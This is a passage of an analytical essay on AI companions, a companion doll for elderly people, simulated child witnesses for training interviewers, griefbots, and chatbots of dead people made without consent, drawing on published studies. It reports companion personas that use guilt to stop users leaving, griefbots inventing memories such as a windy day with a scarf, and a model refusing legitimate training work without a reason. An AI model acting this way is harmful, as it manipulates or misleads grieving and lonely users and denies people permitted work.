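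### Deception, one-sided love and the company's power

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to artificial companions long before Replika. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) he argued that a robot pet greatly benefits its owner only if the owner is deluded about what it is, and that it is wrong to make products that depend on such delusions. Most adults who use Replika know that it is software, and people can be moved by a novel without believing a word of it. But knowing this in general does not protect someone from every particular claim. A persona that says it will suffer if the user logs off gives him a false reason to stay. Sparrow's objection is persuasive against claims like this, and a company could forbid them without banning affection. (Whether a warm persona also makes a model less truthful about other things is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

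Another complaint is that the love goes only one way. A simulated wife has no needs of her own, cannot really refuse and will never leave unless the company makes her. John Danaher replied to a similar worry in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He argued that we cannot see into our human friends' minds either and judge them by how they consistently behave, so a robot that behaves like a friend could count as one. This argument is hard to apply to Replika, because a product decision in February 2023 ended the consistent behaviour overnight. Still, a one-sided attachment can be valuable, as it is when people love fictional characters or the dead.

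The more practical fear is that a partner who always agrees will make human partners seem like too much trouble. The case of the interviewee who preferred the character to people supports this somewhat, but nobody has followed users of simulated spouses long enough to know how often it happens. For a housebound widower, the realistic alternative may be an evening alone rather than a human relationship. If the app makes his evenings better, the mere possibility that it would harm someone else is a poor reason to take it from him.

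Luka's power over the persona is harder to excuse. A human husband may change or leave, but no company can edit him or charge more for seeing him. The experiment with the cold companion suggests that advance notice and a way to keep the old version would help, though mourning remained well above the level for an unchanged companion. In the study of 30 disruptions, users also reacted worse when they had less support through the change. Governments can cause similar losses, as China has by banning virtual partners for minors.

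But a company must sometimes change a persona quickly. Nobody should have preserved the version of Sarai that encouraged Chail, even if he would have grieved for her. The company should fix dangerous behaviour at once, explain the change and leave the rest of the persona alone. In 2023, Luka instead removed a feature from adults worldwide without explaining why their companions had rejected them.

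Respect for adults' autonomy is a good reason to let them have simulated spouses. People often take greater emotional risks, including in some marriages. But the argument depends on the user choosing freely, which is doubtful if the persona uses guilt to stop him leaving or if he is psychotic. It therefore doesn't justify personas that manipulate users who say goodbye, and it is compatible with strict rules on how a persona responds to a crisis.

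Desde Abajo's *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (2026) reports that Replika now says it limits explicit romantic content and actively warns users about emotional dependence, but that people on its forums still have feelings for their companions. Replika is meant to produce such feelings, so they do not by themselves show that the warnings have failed. It would be more useful to know whether the persona makes it harder for users to close the app when they want to, keep seeing their friends or cancel the subscription.

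## Child characters built for care, training and testing

A ban on models playing children would end several uses that have nothing to do with sexual or romantic role-play, such as a companion doll for old people and simulated witnesses that police officers practise on. It would, however, be simpler to write than a rule about what child characters may do.

### A grandchild for people who live alone

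Hyodol, a soft, talking doll from a South Korean company of the same name, plays a grandchild of about seven. It reminds its owner to eat and take her medicine, asks about her mood, pain and sleep, and offers songs, quizzes and exercises. It also responds when she strokes its head or holds its hand. Its conversation comes partly from ChatGPT and partly from scripts that Kim Ji-hee, the company's head, based on interviews with old people.

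Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026) reports that Kim deliberately made the character dependent on its owner. She explained that many older Koreans spent their lives providing for a family and feel empty when nobody needs them. The doll therefore asks for a pat on the head or a share of a snack, although it cannot eat. One of its greetings for a returning owner includes "I waited for you all day" and a request to come along next time. De Freitas and colleagues counted similar appeals to guilt as manipulation when companion apps used them on users saying goodbye. An owner who feels guilty may hesitate to go out, and the company could keep the warm welcome without the complaint.

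The company says about 14,500 dolls are in use in South Korea, some in private homes and others in nursing homes or on loan from local governments. The Korean newspaper article *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026) reports only about 500 across 185 local governments. That would be fewer than three dolls per government, and a single study had 278 users, so the lower figure is probably a mistake or a count of something narrower.

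### Loneliness, depression and medication

That study is Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*. The participants lived in areas with little medical care. Their average age was almost 81, and 93% lived alone. They answered questionnaires when they received the doll and again about six months later.

| Measure | Scale | At the start | About six months later |
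|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | 0 to 15, higher is worse | 6.69 | 5.05 |
| People at high risk of depression | Number out of 278 | 92 | 51 |
| Loneliness | 20 to 80, higher is lonelier | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| Taking medicine as prescribed | 0 to 20, higher is better | 11.2 | 12.2 |

All four changes were statistically significant, but the study had no comparison group. The participants were also receiving home care and video sessions with psychologists. They filled in most of the first questionnaires in winter and the second ones in summer or autumn, when people may feel better anyway. Those who started more conversations with the doll improved more, though feeling better may also have made them more talkative. Among 14 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, no change was statistically significant. That group is too small to show that the doll doesn't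 help such patients, but the result doesn't support using it to treat them.

Other results are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of an AI care robot that had a comparison group, with 30 older people in each group. The study reported benefits for loneliness and depression. The same review covers a study of Hyodol in which the reductions were not statistically significant.

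In *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, Lee, Baek and Park (2026) followed 12 regular Hyodol users for eight months and analysed more than 13,000 pieces of conversation. The four older users came to treat the doll as family. Four middle-aged men, who talked to it most, treated it as a friend or colleague, and as a group they became lonelier. Four men are too few to show whether the doll was responsible, and a character designed for grandparents may have suited them badly. But the finding is a good reason not to measure a companion's success by how much people talk to it.

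### Objections to the doll

Sparrow objects that the benefits of robot pets depend on a delusion. This objection is most serious for an owner with dementia, who may believe that a real child lives with her. Most owners probably know that Hyodol is a doll, including those who knit it clothes or tuck it in at night. Lee and colleagues selected people who were cognitively able to hold a conversation, so their findings provide little evidence about owners who are confused.

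Care homes have long given ordinary dolls to people with dementia, and some residents who take the doll for a baby find it calming. The Hyodol doll also talks, so a resident may believe that a hungry grandchild has been waiting alone for her. Correcting her every time could be unkind, and she may soon forget the correction. It would be better to remove lines that imply the child has been suffering, and to watch how she reacts to the rest. Other owners would lose some of the feeling of being needed if these lines were removed, so care homes might need their own version of the character.

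Attachment is a problem even for owners who understand what the doll is. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old with limited contact with her daughter, told AFP that she never gets hurt when she is with Hyodol, and she prefers it to people. She could lose it if the company closed or her local authority ended the scheme. Lee and colleagues took the robots back at the end of their study, after some users had treated them as relatives for months.

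The doll also collects information. According to Kim, the company uses voice recordings only to train its chatbot, and owners agree in advance to share certain health-related recordings with welfare workers. Some monitoring is useful in a country where more than 3,920 people died alone and lay undiscovered for long periods in 2024. But a woman may tell a grandchild things she would never tell an official, and months later may not remember who else receives them. Researchers have also tried to detect depression from how people use the doll. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* reports that their system caught most people at risk but raised many false alarms, each of which could lead to an unnecessary check on someone who was well.

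A nurse who recommended the doll to Bang had seen it ease depression considerably, but worried that families would visit less if they thought a device was caring for their parents. None of the studies above reports how often relatives visited, though a future trial could easily record this. Until one does, local authorities should lend the dolls without using them as a reason to cut home visits. This would be more proportionate than a general ban on simulated relatives for elderly people, which China proposed and then dropped.

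### Practising on a simulated witness

In many investigations of child abuse, the child's account is almost the only evidence. An interviewer can spoil it with suggestive questions such as "You were there, weren't you?", because a young child may agree with an adult or come to remember something that never happened. Guidelines recommend open invitations such as "Tell me what happened". Most interviewers know this, but many find it hard to do in a real interview. They need practice, but it would be wrong to use child actors to rehearse interviews about abuse.

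Psychologists have therefore built simulated children. In the version that police in Estonia used, a trained operator classified each spoken question, and software then played a video clip in reply, choosing the answer using probabilities from research on real children. In an example from *AI avatar tells you what happened*, the character gives no answer when an interviewer asks about something it does not remember. If the interviewer repeats the question, there is a fixed chance that the answer becomes yes. An interviewer who presses too hard can produce a false allegation this way and learn about the mistake afterwards.

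In *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children*, Kask, Pompedda and colleagues (2022) tested this training on 22 police investigators. All interviewed four simulated children, but only half received feedback after each interview. The feedback explained what had "happened" to the child and why some of their questions were good and others bad. Most of the other half later interviewed four more simulated children and received feedback.

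The investigators also supplied transcripts of 36 interviews with real children. Recommended types of question rose from 48% of all questions before the training with feedback to 59% afterwards, and suggestive questions fell from about six per interview to about two. Children who had not already reported abuse were no less likely to do so when the interviewer asked fewer direct questions, although some interviewers had feared they would be.

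The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. Two investigators dropped out and three others supplied no transcripts, so the researchers abandoned their planned comparison between the groups and instead compared all interviews from before and after the feedback. Only 12 of the 36 interviews took place after the feedback, and the investigators chose which transcripts to submit. The p-value of 0.022 also comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

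There is more evidence about performance within the simulation. *AI avatar tells you what happened* cites a pooled analysis of 2,208 simulated interviews by 394 people, which found that feedback led to better questions and more correct conclusions. In *Experience and Long‐Term Training Effects in Simulated Child Sexual Abuse Interviews* (2025), Pompedda, Segal and colleagues trained 31 child-protection workers and 35 students and found no substantial decline in performance after four months. The experienced workers did not ask better questions than the students.

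Newer systems replace the clips with a language model. *Role-Playing LLMs in Professional Communication Training* (Tuggener, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swiss system in which forensic psychologists write a true story and some false ones for each character. The character has a truthfulness score that starts at 10, and a separate program lowers it after bad questions. Introducing a sexual detail that the child has not mentioned lowers it by three points. When the score falls below eight, the program replaces the true story in the system prompt with a false one that confirms the interviewer's suspicion. The score can recover if the interviewer then asks three unproblematic questions, but once it falls below four, the account stays distorted.

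Seven people tried the Swiss system for 15 minutes and mostly liked it, but the study did not measure whether it improved their questioning. While choosing a model, the researchers rejected Google's Gemini because it refused to answer and gave no reason. A flat ban on child personas would make every model refuse. OpenAI's exception for non-graphic educational discussion of abuse seems to allow this kind of training.

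Companies already sell similar products. Police Chief Magazine's *AI and the Art of Effective Interviewing* promotes EchoMind, a trainer built on a language model, and cites the earlier research on avatars as support. But the Estonian police in that research practised on fixed clips, selected using probabilities taken from studies of children. A language model composes its own answers, so buyers should ask for evidence that EchoMind also improves real interviews.

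### Simulated pupils and simulated child users

Teachers can train in a similar way. Kask and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which teachers questioned a simulated five-year-old three times in a week and received feedback. When they later interviewed an adult playing a child, 50% of their questions were open, up from 13%. For classroom teaching, a simulated pupil needs to make plausible mistakes. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) mentions a model that other researchers fine-tuned to reproduce common algebra errors. With such a model, a trainee could practise working out the misunderstanding behind a wrong answer before teaching a real class. Other simulated pupils are used to try out exam questions, which is cheaper than testing the questions on a few hundred children.

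Safety researchers also use simulated child users to test how chatbots treat children, as adults posing as children did in the ParentsTogether test. Programs can hold many more conversations than adult volunteers. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ChildSafe, which tests language models using simulated children at different stages of development. This kind of testing would be harder if every model refused to play a child.

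### Whether models simulate children faithfully

Early experiments suggested that models could imitate both children's way of talking and their abilities. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023), Salewski and colleagues told models to play a game with two slot machines as characters aged 2 to 20. Models playing older characters explored less, made more use of what they had learned and won more.

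In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities to fit the persona they simulate* (2024), Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six. The simulated children took false-belief tests, such as predicting where a person will look for an object that was moved in their absence. Older characters gave more correct answers and used more complex language. GPT-4 followed the development of real children more closely than GPT-3.5 but was sometimes too accurate.

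These models are now old, and newer ones have done badly on other tests. Balog and Bakken gave six models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11 had taken, and told them to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might not always be right. The real pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly, while the models answered between 96% and 99%. The more capable models were generally no closer to the children. Random guessing got only 38% right, but it produced a more realistic spread of scores than any model.

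Shen and colleagues gave models tasks based on a standard intelligence test for children and told them to act as if they were 7, 10, 13 or 16 years old. GPT-5.4 scored 53% of the available points as a 7-year-old, 46% as a 13-year-old and 52% as a 16-year-old. When playing the 7-year-old, it got a perfect score on both memory tests but only 9% on a block-arranging task, a combination of abilities that no ordinary child has.

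The earlier and later findings may differ because they used different tasks. False-belief tests are famous, and many textbooks give the ages at which children pass them, so a model could reproduce those results without being able to think like a four-year-old in general. It would have much less to copy when answering an unfamiliar question about a Norwegian reading passage. Everyday behaviour can go wrong in the same way. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025), a simulated seven-year-old asked for coffee when tired.

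More specific limits help only partly. In one of Balog and Bakken's methods, the model picks at most four facts from the passage, and a program then removes the passage before the model sees the questions. With the best model, this reduced the gap between the average scores of simulated and real pupils from about 28 percentage points to 3. But the averages don't show that the simulated pupils still often struggled with different questions from the real ones. The correlation between question difficulty for simulated and real pupils was 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils.

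A childish voice and simple words can hide such faults from a trainee. When Tuggener and colleagues put about 250 typical interview questions to three models, ChatGPT 3.5 replied "What?" or "I don't know" 49 times, and Claude 3 Haiku only six times. An officer who practised on a character that answers nearly everything might be unprepared for a real four-year-old who keeps saying "I don't know". The officer might then ask leading questions or suspect that the child was hiding something. Developers can reduce this risk by using records of real children. The chatbot in *Enhancing questioning skills through child avatar chatbot training with feedback*, which plays a six-year-old girl in a case of suspected physical abuse, uses a model fine-tuned on interview data. An imperfect character can still be good training if the officer's interviews with real children improve, so developers need to measure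 those interviews too.

How realistic a simulated child must be depends on what researchers want to learn. To test whether an app flirts with a user who says she is 12, they mainly need to state her age clearly, and it hardly matters if the rest of her writing is too mature. Predicting whether a real 12-year-old would believe the app's character or keep its secrets requires a simulation that makes a child's mistakes. A model that reasons like an adult might see through the manipulation and end the conversation, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the app was safe.

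## Griefbots: what bereaved users experienced in two studies

Unlike police officers who practise on a simulated child, people who use a griefbot can compare it with a real person, whom they usually knew for years. They can quickly tell whether the chatbot sounds right, but they have much more trouble checking what it tells them about the past, because the person who could have corrected it is dead.

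### How people make a griefbot

The simplest griefbots only quote the dead person. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes "Fredbot", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil created to represent his dead father, Fred. It answers relatives' questions only with exact quotations from what Fred left behind, such as his letters. Other griefbots write new sentences in the dead person's style. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company Luka later launched Replika, made one by training a neural network on text messages from a friend who had died in an accident. HereAfter, a commercial service, records interviews with customers and gives their relatives a chatbot that can play them back.

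A user can create a griefbot without an archive or a specialised company. She can describe her grandmother to a general chatbot, add a few of her grandmother's favourite phrases and ask it to answer as her. Some apps can also copy the grandmother's voice from old recordings. But a short description leaves out most of the grandmother's life, and the model fills the gaps with details that seem plausible for a woman like her.

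Morris and Brubaker set out seven choices for anyone designing a griefbot:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Who creates it | The person, before dying, or someone else, with or without permission |
| When people start using it | During the person's life, or only after the death |
| How it presents itself | As the dead person (first-person mode), or as a source that talks about them (third-person mode) |
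| How many there are | One for everybody, or several for different audiences |
| Whether it changes | Fixed at the death, or able to age and take in later events |
| Whether it has a body | A chatbot only, or a robot or virtual-reality figure |
| Whom it represents | A person, or an animal such as a family pet |

The choices affect one another. For example, a man who prepares his own griefbot could make one version for his wife and another for his colleagues that never mentions his health. If his family makes it after he dies, they have to guess what he would have kept private and whether he would have agreed to a griefbot at all.

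### Continuing bonds

Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023) point out in *The "Conversation" about Loss* that many treatments for grief have aimed to help mourners detach from the dead person and move on. In the 1990s the grief researchers Klass, Silverman and Nickman proposed a different view, known as continuing bonds. They argued that a mourner may keep a relationship with the dead person for life, and that this can be a normal part of grieving. For example, a widow might visit her husband's grave to tell him about their grandchildren.

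Griefbots seem to fit this view well, except that they reply. Morris and Brubaker note that the dead normally don't, so mourners imagine what they would have said. Evidence that people benefit from talking at a graveside therefore can't show that they would benefit from an answer.

A second theory, from Stroebe and Schut, holds that mourners need to move between attending to the loss and rebuilding their lives, with some control over when they do each. Companion apps already send unprompted messages, and a griefbot that did this could pull a widower back into mourning as he was leaving to meet a friend. Morris and Brubaker also warn of a "second death" if the company behind a griefbot closes. The grief of Replika users in 2023 makes this plausible. They add that most such worries come from Western research. Chinese rituals for ancestors, for instance, treat communication with the dead as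 ordinary.

### The University of Colorado Boulder study

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) let 16 bereaved adults try a griefbot in both first-person and third-person mode. The participants were 22 to 50 years old, and ten chose a grandparent as the bot's subject. Each participant wrote a short description of the dead person's character and manner of speaking, then exchanged text messages with each version for about 20 minutes during a video call, in random order. The third-person version introduced itself as something like a family archivist.

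A researcher with the camera off copied every message into ChatGPT, checked GPT-4's reply and sent it on, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time. Participants knew the researcher was there. The researchers edited the replies only lightly, but their screening protected participants from anything cruel or absurd. A commercial app might not provide that protection.

Most participants preferred the first-person version. One man felt he was actually talking with his grandfather, and a 32-year-old woman said she was getting "the closure I needed so bad". A 50-year-old woman remembered her grandmother promising to visit her after death. She thanked the griefbot for keeping the promise and asked it to come again. She treated the conversation as the promised visit even though the researchers had told her that the system was a simulation.

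CU Boulder's article on the study, *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, says participants preferred the first-person version "across the board", but the paper reports exceptions. A woman who had lost her mother preferred the third-person version because it "felt less like impersonating", and found the first-person version almost too real. Another participant thought the third-person version was more like her grandmother, who used to talk at her and rarely let her reply.

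Third-person mode also did less than its designers intended to keep users from treating the bot as their relative. Several participants began calling it "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself as someone who would speak about their relative, and nobody made the opposite switch. A rule requiring third-person mode would stop a griefbot from claiming to be the dead person, but many users would probably still talk to it as if it were.

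Tone mattered more to participants than facts. One man's griefbot had accurate information about his stepfather but called him "champ", which his stepfather would never have done, and he couldn't get back into the conversation. One woman's griefbot used Spanish endearments that her grandmother didn't use, though she was willing to overlook them. Another participant complained that the replies were long and dry, more like emails than text messages.

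Accuracy may still matter to mourners in other situations. The griefbots worked from only brief descriptions, so they had few known facts to get wrong, and nobody was relying on the answers for anything practical. When participants asked about things they had forgotten or never known, they could judge only whether the reply sounded right. A son who asks where his father kept the will needs a correct answer.

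Several participants worried about coming to rely on the first-person version. One imagined using it for months and said, "I don't know if I would like the person I would become". More often, participants worried about other people. One woman feared that her brother, who was still asking how the dead woman could have done this to him, would get addicted because no answer would satisfy him. According to CU Boulder, all 16 participants said they would use a griefbot again, and almost all feared its effect on grieving relatives. They were guessing after about 40 minutes of use, and may have been too confident about themselves or too pessimistic about their families.

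Manning and colleagues conclude that a user's relationship with the dead person shapes the whole experience. This is plausible, but the paper reports those relationships carelessly. It identifies the person one participant lost as a grandmother in one passage, a mother in another and a sister in a third.

### The Fudan University study

People who choose to use a griefbot for months may behave differently from volunteers in a single session. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for at least a month, two of them for two years. Seventeen used Doubao, a general chatbot from ByteDance, alone or with other apps. Most had simulated a parent or grandparent, though one woman had simulated her boyfriend and another a celebrity.

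Users created much of the character themselves. One left out family matters that she thought her grandmother would have wanted to keep private. Another corrected her simulated father by telling him that he never used to talk to her that way. A man whose simulated uncle kept forgetting things decided that this was normal at his uncle's age, and took the technical fault as a sign of authenticity.

Many bereaved users found comfort in talking to a griefbot. One woman's friend had told her that what was done was done and she had to move forward, but the chatbot was always available to listen. Another woman felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She felt forgiven when she talked to the simulated grandmother, although she knew it wasn't real. A third called her griefbot a crutch that could support her for a moment.

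The portraits tended to become kinder than the people had been. A woman whose father had been stubborn and stern said she would gradually forget those traits because she did not want him to be like that. The app could reinforce this because it had only what users gave it and kept returning the same selected memories to them. One participant said her memories of her grandmother had become more vivid as a result, but these would mostly be the ones she had chosen to enter.

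Some users also told the griefbot about their present lives, and the model had to write about things no one had described to it. A 29-year-old woman showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The reply described a very windy day when the grandmother told her to wear her scarf and she wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten a real event, "or did the agent invent it?"

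The model almost certainly made up the scarf, just as it would make up Ruth's failed driving tests. Ruth isn't a real person, so nobody can misremember her, but this woman had a real grandmother, and the story could have been true.

Li and Lan describe a general progression in which invented memories eventually blur with real ones. The scarf is the only example they quote of a user who could not place a memory, and they do not report how many others had the same experience. The woman questioned whether the memory was real and had not come to believe that it was. The interviews show how a griefbot can cause this uncertainty, but not how often users come to believe in events that never happened.

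### An earlier study of ten mourners

Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners in 2023, nine of them men. Only five had simulated the dead person. Three used Project December, a service built on GPT-2 and GPT-3, one used Replika, and one, a software engineer, trained his own chatbot on conversations with his father. The other five used Replika as a friend or romantic partner while they grieved.

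They described comfort similar to what users reported in the later studies. A man who had never been close to his father used the simulation to have the conversation he had missed. He was touched when it offered to pray for him, though he remarked that any pastor might have said the same prayer. A woman turned to her simulated father late at night, partly because she worried about wearing out her friends. She thought talking to friends and family was more effective, but they weren't always available.

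Many of the mourners said they still valued human company, and a widower with a Replika partner had made new friends, although the researchers had expected that attachment to a chatbot might make mourners withdraw from other people. The researchers had recruited people who were already using chatbots, and acknowledged that this may be why they found nobody who had failed to connect with one.

These older systems made many mistakes. One man said his simulated fiancée sometimes wrote something nonsensical, which reminded him that he was talking to a simulation. Li and Lan also found that errors made users step back and think about what was real. Better models will presumably make fewer of these mistakes, so users may find it harder to step back.

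### Whether griefbots distort memory

The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls the danger in the scarf story mnemonic distortion. It occurs when a griefbot's false statements become part of a user's memory of the dead person, so that the user's idea of that person comes partly from the machine. Ward's paper, *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*, appeared in Philosophy & Technology on 3 November 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) quotes the paper's definition and sets out the argument.

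The argument begins with what Ward calls "boundary conflation": a griefbot presents recorded facts, guesses and inventions in the same voice, with nothing to show which is which. For example, a simulated grandmother might mention the tomatoes she grew, which she really did describe in a letter. She might then give an opinion of the new mayor, which the model has guessed from her other views, and recall a windy day that never happened.

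The accurate statements make the inaccurate ones more convincing. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author one knows well, where the reader sees that the familiar parts are right and so trusts the rest, including passages the biographer invented. Users also tend to overestimate how accurate language models are and to trust a source more when it responds to them, and grief can impair their judgement. Users who want only comfort are still at risk, because a griefbot produces new claims about the person anyway. For example, someone who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought.

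People have always idealised the dead. In Pillay's *‘The Dead Have Never Been This Talkative’*, the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus recalls that her grandfather constantly shouted at his wife, yet once he was dead he became "the most wonderful man in the world". The woman who wanted to forget her father's sternness might also have idealised him without a chatbot, so the idealised portraits in the Fudan study are weak evidence of a new kind of harm.

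Ward accepts that memory is unreliable and that a brother's version of events can change one's own, but argues that a griefbot is especially risky because the user did not create the false detail and cannot easily check it. The first reason applies equally to the brother's stories, which the user did not create either. But the brother was usually there, or heard the story from someone who was, and he can be questioned about it. The story of the scarf is not based on any real afternoon, and it comes in the voice of the grandmother, who would have been one of the best witnesses.

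*Narrative deference* (Byrne, 2024) quotes an only child who wrote, "My childhood is now only remembered by me," to show how much people rely on others to confirm their memories. A griefbot would seem to offer her a second witness to her childhood, but she would have no surviving relative to tell her when it was wrong.

Experiments show that chatbots can produce false memories in other settings. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested 200 people in simulated interviews about a crime. Some answered suggestive questions from a chatbot built on a language model, while others answered them from a scripted chatbot or in a survey, or were not asked any. The language model amplified false memories. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* covers another experiment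 by members of the group, in which chatbots slipped misinformation into a conversation.

In both experiments, the researchers tried to mislead participants, but not about someone they loved. Mourners may be harder to mislead because they have years of real memories to compare with a false one. They may also be easier to mislead if they badly want the false memory to be true. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

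The harm depends on what the false memory is about. A woman who wrongly believes that a playful moment with a scarf happened is harmed very little. Morris and Brubaker give the example of a son who hears from a griefbot that his father strongly preferred his sibling. If the claim is made up, it could damage his memory of his father and his relationship with his sibling.

Ward thinks the risk depends on a griefbot's design. Fredbot largely avoids it by using only real quotations. A generative griefbot could show the letter or recording behind a memory and mark everything else as a guess. Li and Lan similarly suggest considering how to flag invented memories. Third-person mode alone would not be enough. In the Boulder study, the archivist wrote that a participant's grandmother might have spoken "with a slight shake of the head", and the participant thought this was true to character. GPT-4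 probably made up the gesture, since it had only a short description of her.

Labeling only claims about past events would be more sensible than labeling every sentence, which would spoil the closeness that participants valued. The simulated grandmother could still tell her granddaughter to dress warmly, but if she told a story about what happened on a windy day, the app would mark it as invented unless it had a source.

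### Prolonged grief, children and long use

Prolonged grief disorder is intense yearning and distress that continue to disrupt someone's life after a death, usually for more than six or twelve months, depending on the definition. According to Xygkou and colleagues, about 10% of bereaved people develop it. If the 42 people in the Boulder and Fudan studies were typical mourners, about four of them would have it. Neither paper reports a diagnosis for anyone, so it is unclear from these studies whether a griefbot helps people with the disorder or keeps them from recovering. Only two of the Boulder participants had lost the person within the past year, none had chosen a griefbot of a partner or child, and the researchers checked beforehand that they felt ready.

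The studies provide almost no evidence about children. The Boulder study recruited only adults, and the youngest person in the Fudan study was a 17-year-old who had simulated the celebrity. The engineer in the 2023 study let his daughter talk to the simulation of her grandfather, whom she had never met. Afterwards she had questions that the chatbot couldn't answer, and he sometimes had to step in and explain. Unlike an adult who remembers the dead person, she can't compare the chatbot with her own memories, so she depends on her father to tell her when it is wrong. Manning, whose sister died when they were children, told CU Boulder that it was "a very scary thought" to imagine himself at 11, alone at night with ChatGPT answering as her.

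Evidence on long-term use is also limited. According to Undark (2024), the company Séance AI intends its griefbot for short-term use, to provide a sense of closure, but some people in the Fudan study had used griefbots for a year or more. The researchers interviewed each person once and excluded anyone who had used a griefbot for less than a month. The study therefore missed people who found the experience upsetting and stopped after a week, and it could not track whether the others' grief eased.

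Grief treatments have been tested in controlled trials. HealthDay's *Integrative CBT for Prolonged Grief Beats Present-Centered Therapy* (2024) describes one in which Rita Rosner and colleagues randomly assigned adults with prolonged grief disorder to either cognitive behavioural therapy designed for prolonged grief or present-centred therapy. Assessors did not know which therapy each patient had received. Symptoms fell more after the cognitive behavioural therapy. Psychiatric News (2024) covers another trial, in which Richard Bryant and colleagues gave 100 adults 11 weekly sessions of either grief-focused or mindfulness-based therapy. The grief-focused therapy worked better.

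Researchers can run similar trials of software. Welzel (2025) reports a randomised trial of a digital programme for older people with grief. Tundra Space's *AI-Assisted Grief-Focused Guided Narrative Writing for Subclinical Prolonged Grief Disorder* describes a trial for bereaved Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 19 that compares guided writing with AI assistance, guided writing without feedback, and free writing. None of these four trials tested a chatbot that imitates the dead. Manning and colleagues knew of no earlier study of people's hands-on experience with griefbots, which suggests that clinical research on them has barely begun.

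Nora Freya Lindemann argues that griefbots should count as medical devices, and that their makers should have to prove that they are safe and help people with prolonged grief. It is reasonable to ask this of a company that sells a griefbot as a treatment. The requirement is harder to justify for other griefbots, since most mourners are not ill and other ways of remembering the dead, such as rereading old letters, don't require a trial. The rule would also not cover most of the people in the Fudan study, because they used a general chatbot.

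A useful trial would compare a griefbot with something mourners already do. Some therapists ask patients to write letters to the person who died. Researchers could randomly assign bereaved adults to write these letters or to send the same kind of messages to a griefbot, then measure their grief six months later. Both groups would express what they had left unsaid, so a difference between them would be good evidence about the effect of getting a reply. The researchers could also ask participants and their relatives about specific past events before and after the trial, to find out whether any new memories had come from the griefbot.

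## Recreating the dead without their consent, including dead children

The mourners in the Boulder and Fudan studies chose to talk to a griefbot, but the people it imitated normally had no say. A company, a relative or a stranger can copy a dead person's words, face and voice without ever having asked permission. Sometimes the family has no say either, or the person talking to the simulation doesn't know it is one.

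| Person recreated | Who made the simulation | Who agreed | Who was addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Crecente, murdered at 18 | An unknown Character.AI user | Nobody | Any user of the site |
| Na-yeon, who died at seven | A South Korean broadcaster | Her family | Her mother, and then millions of viewers |
| Joaquin Oliver, murdered at 17 | His parents | His parents | A journalist and his audience |
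| A man killed in a car accident | A technician working for his family | The family, apart from his mother | His mother, who thought he was alive |
| A woman with terminal cancer | A company she hired | The woman herself | Her children |

### Strangers' chatbots of dead teenagers

The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024) describes how Drew Crecente found a chatbot of his daughter Jennifer on Character.AI. Her ex-boyfriend had killed her in 2006, during her last year of school. In October 2024 a Google alert led Crecente to the chatbot, which had her full name and yearbook photograph. Its biography called her a video game journalist, which she never was. Crecente thought an AI system might have written the biography and confused her with his brother Brian, who founded a video game news site.

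Crecente did not talk to the chatbot but wrote to the company, which deleted it. The Daily Dot reports that the character had received 69 inquiries by then, and that he demanded the company block any further attempt to recreate Jennifer. He told the Post that the errors were irrelevant. A more accurate chatbot might well have upset him more, since a stranger would have needed to know more about her to make it.

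BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai* reports that Character.AI hosted chatbots of two British teenagers: Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14, and Brianna Ghey, whom two teenagers murdered when she was 16. Carroll (2024), in *'A gut punch'*, reports that users had also made a chatbot of Brianna's mother, who is alive. In March 2025 Megan Garcia, who was already suing Character.AI over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, discovered that the site hosted a chatbot of him. Her lawyers then found several more, according to Nolan (2025) in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*. They said one had a call feature that used his voice. Some of the automated messages were about his "AI girlfriend", and that relationship is central to her lawsuit.

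Character.AI's terms already banned impersonation, and the company removed these personas when someone complained. It said it also looked for violations itself, using lists of blocked names. But a list blocks only the names someone has added, so relatives, lawyers and journalists did much of the searching. The company could have held back any character with a real person's photograph until the creator showed that they had permission. This would have annoyed some fans of living celebrities, but that is a minor problem compared with what Crecente found.

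The parents have a clear complaint in all these cases. Their distress was easy to foresee, and an invented character could have given users almost everything they got from chatting with the personas. The complaint also holds when the dead person was famous. CGTN (2026) reports that the father of Qiao Renliang, a Chinese singer who died by suicide in 2016, demanded the removal of AI videos in which his son told fans that he was "not really gone". He compared the videos to salt in a wound.

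### Parents who recreate a child

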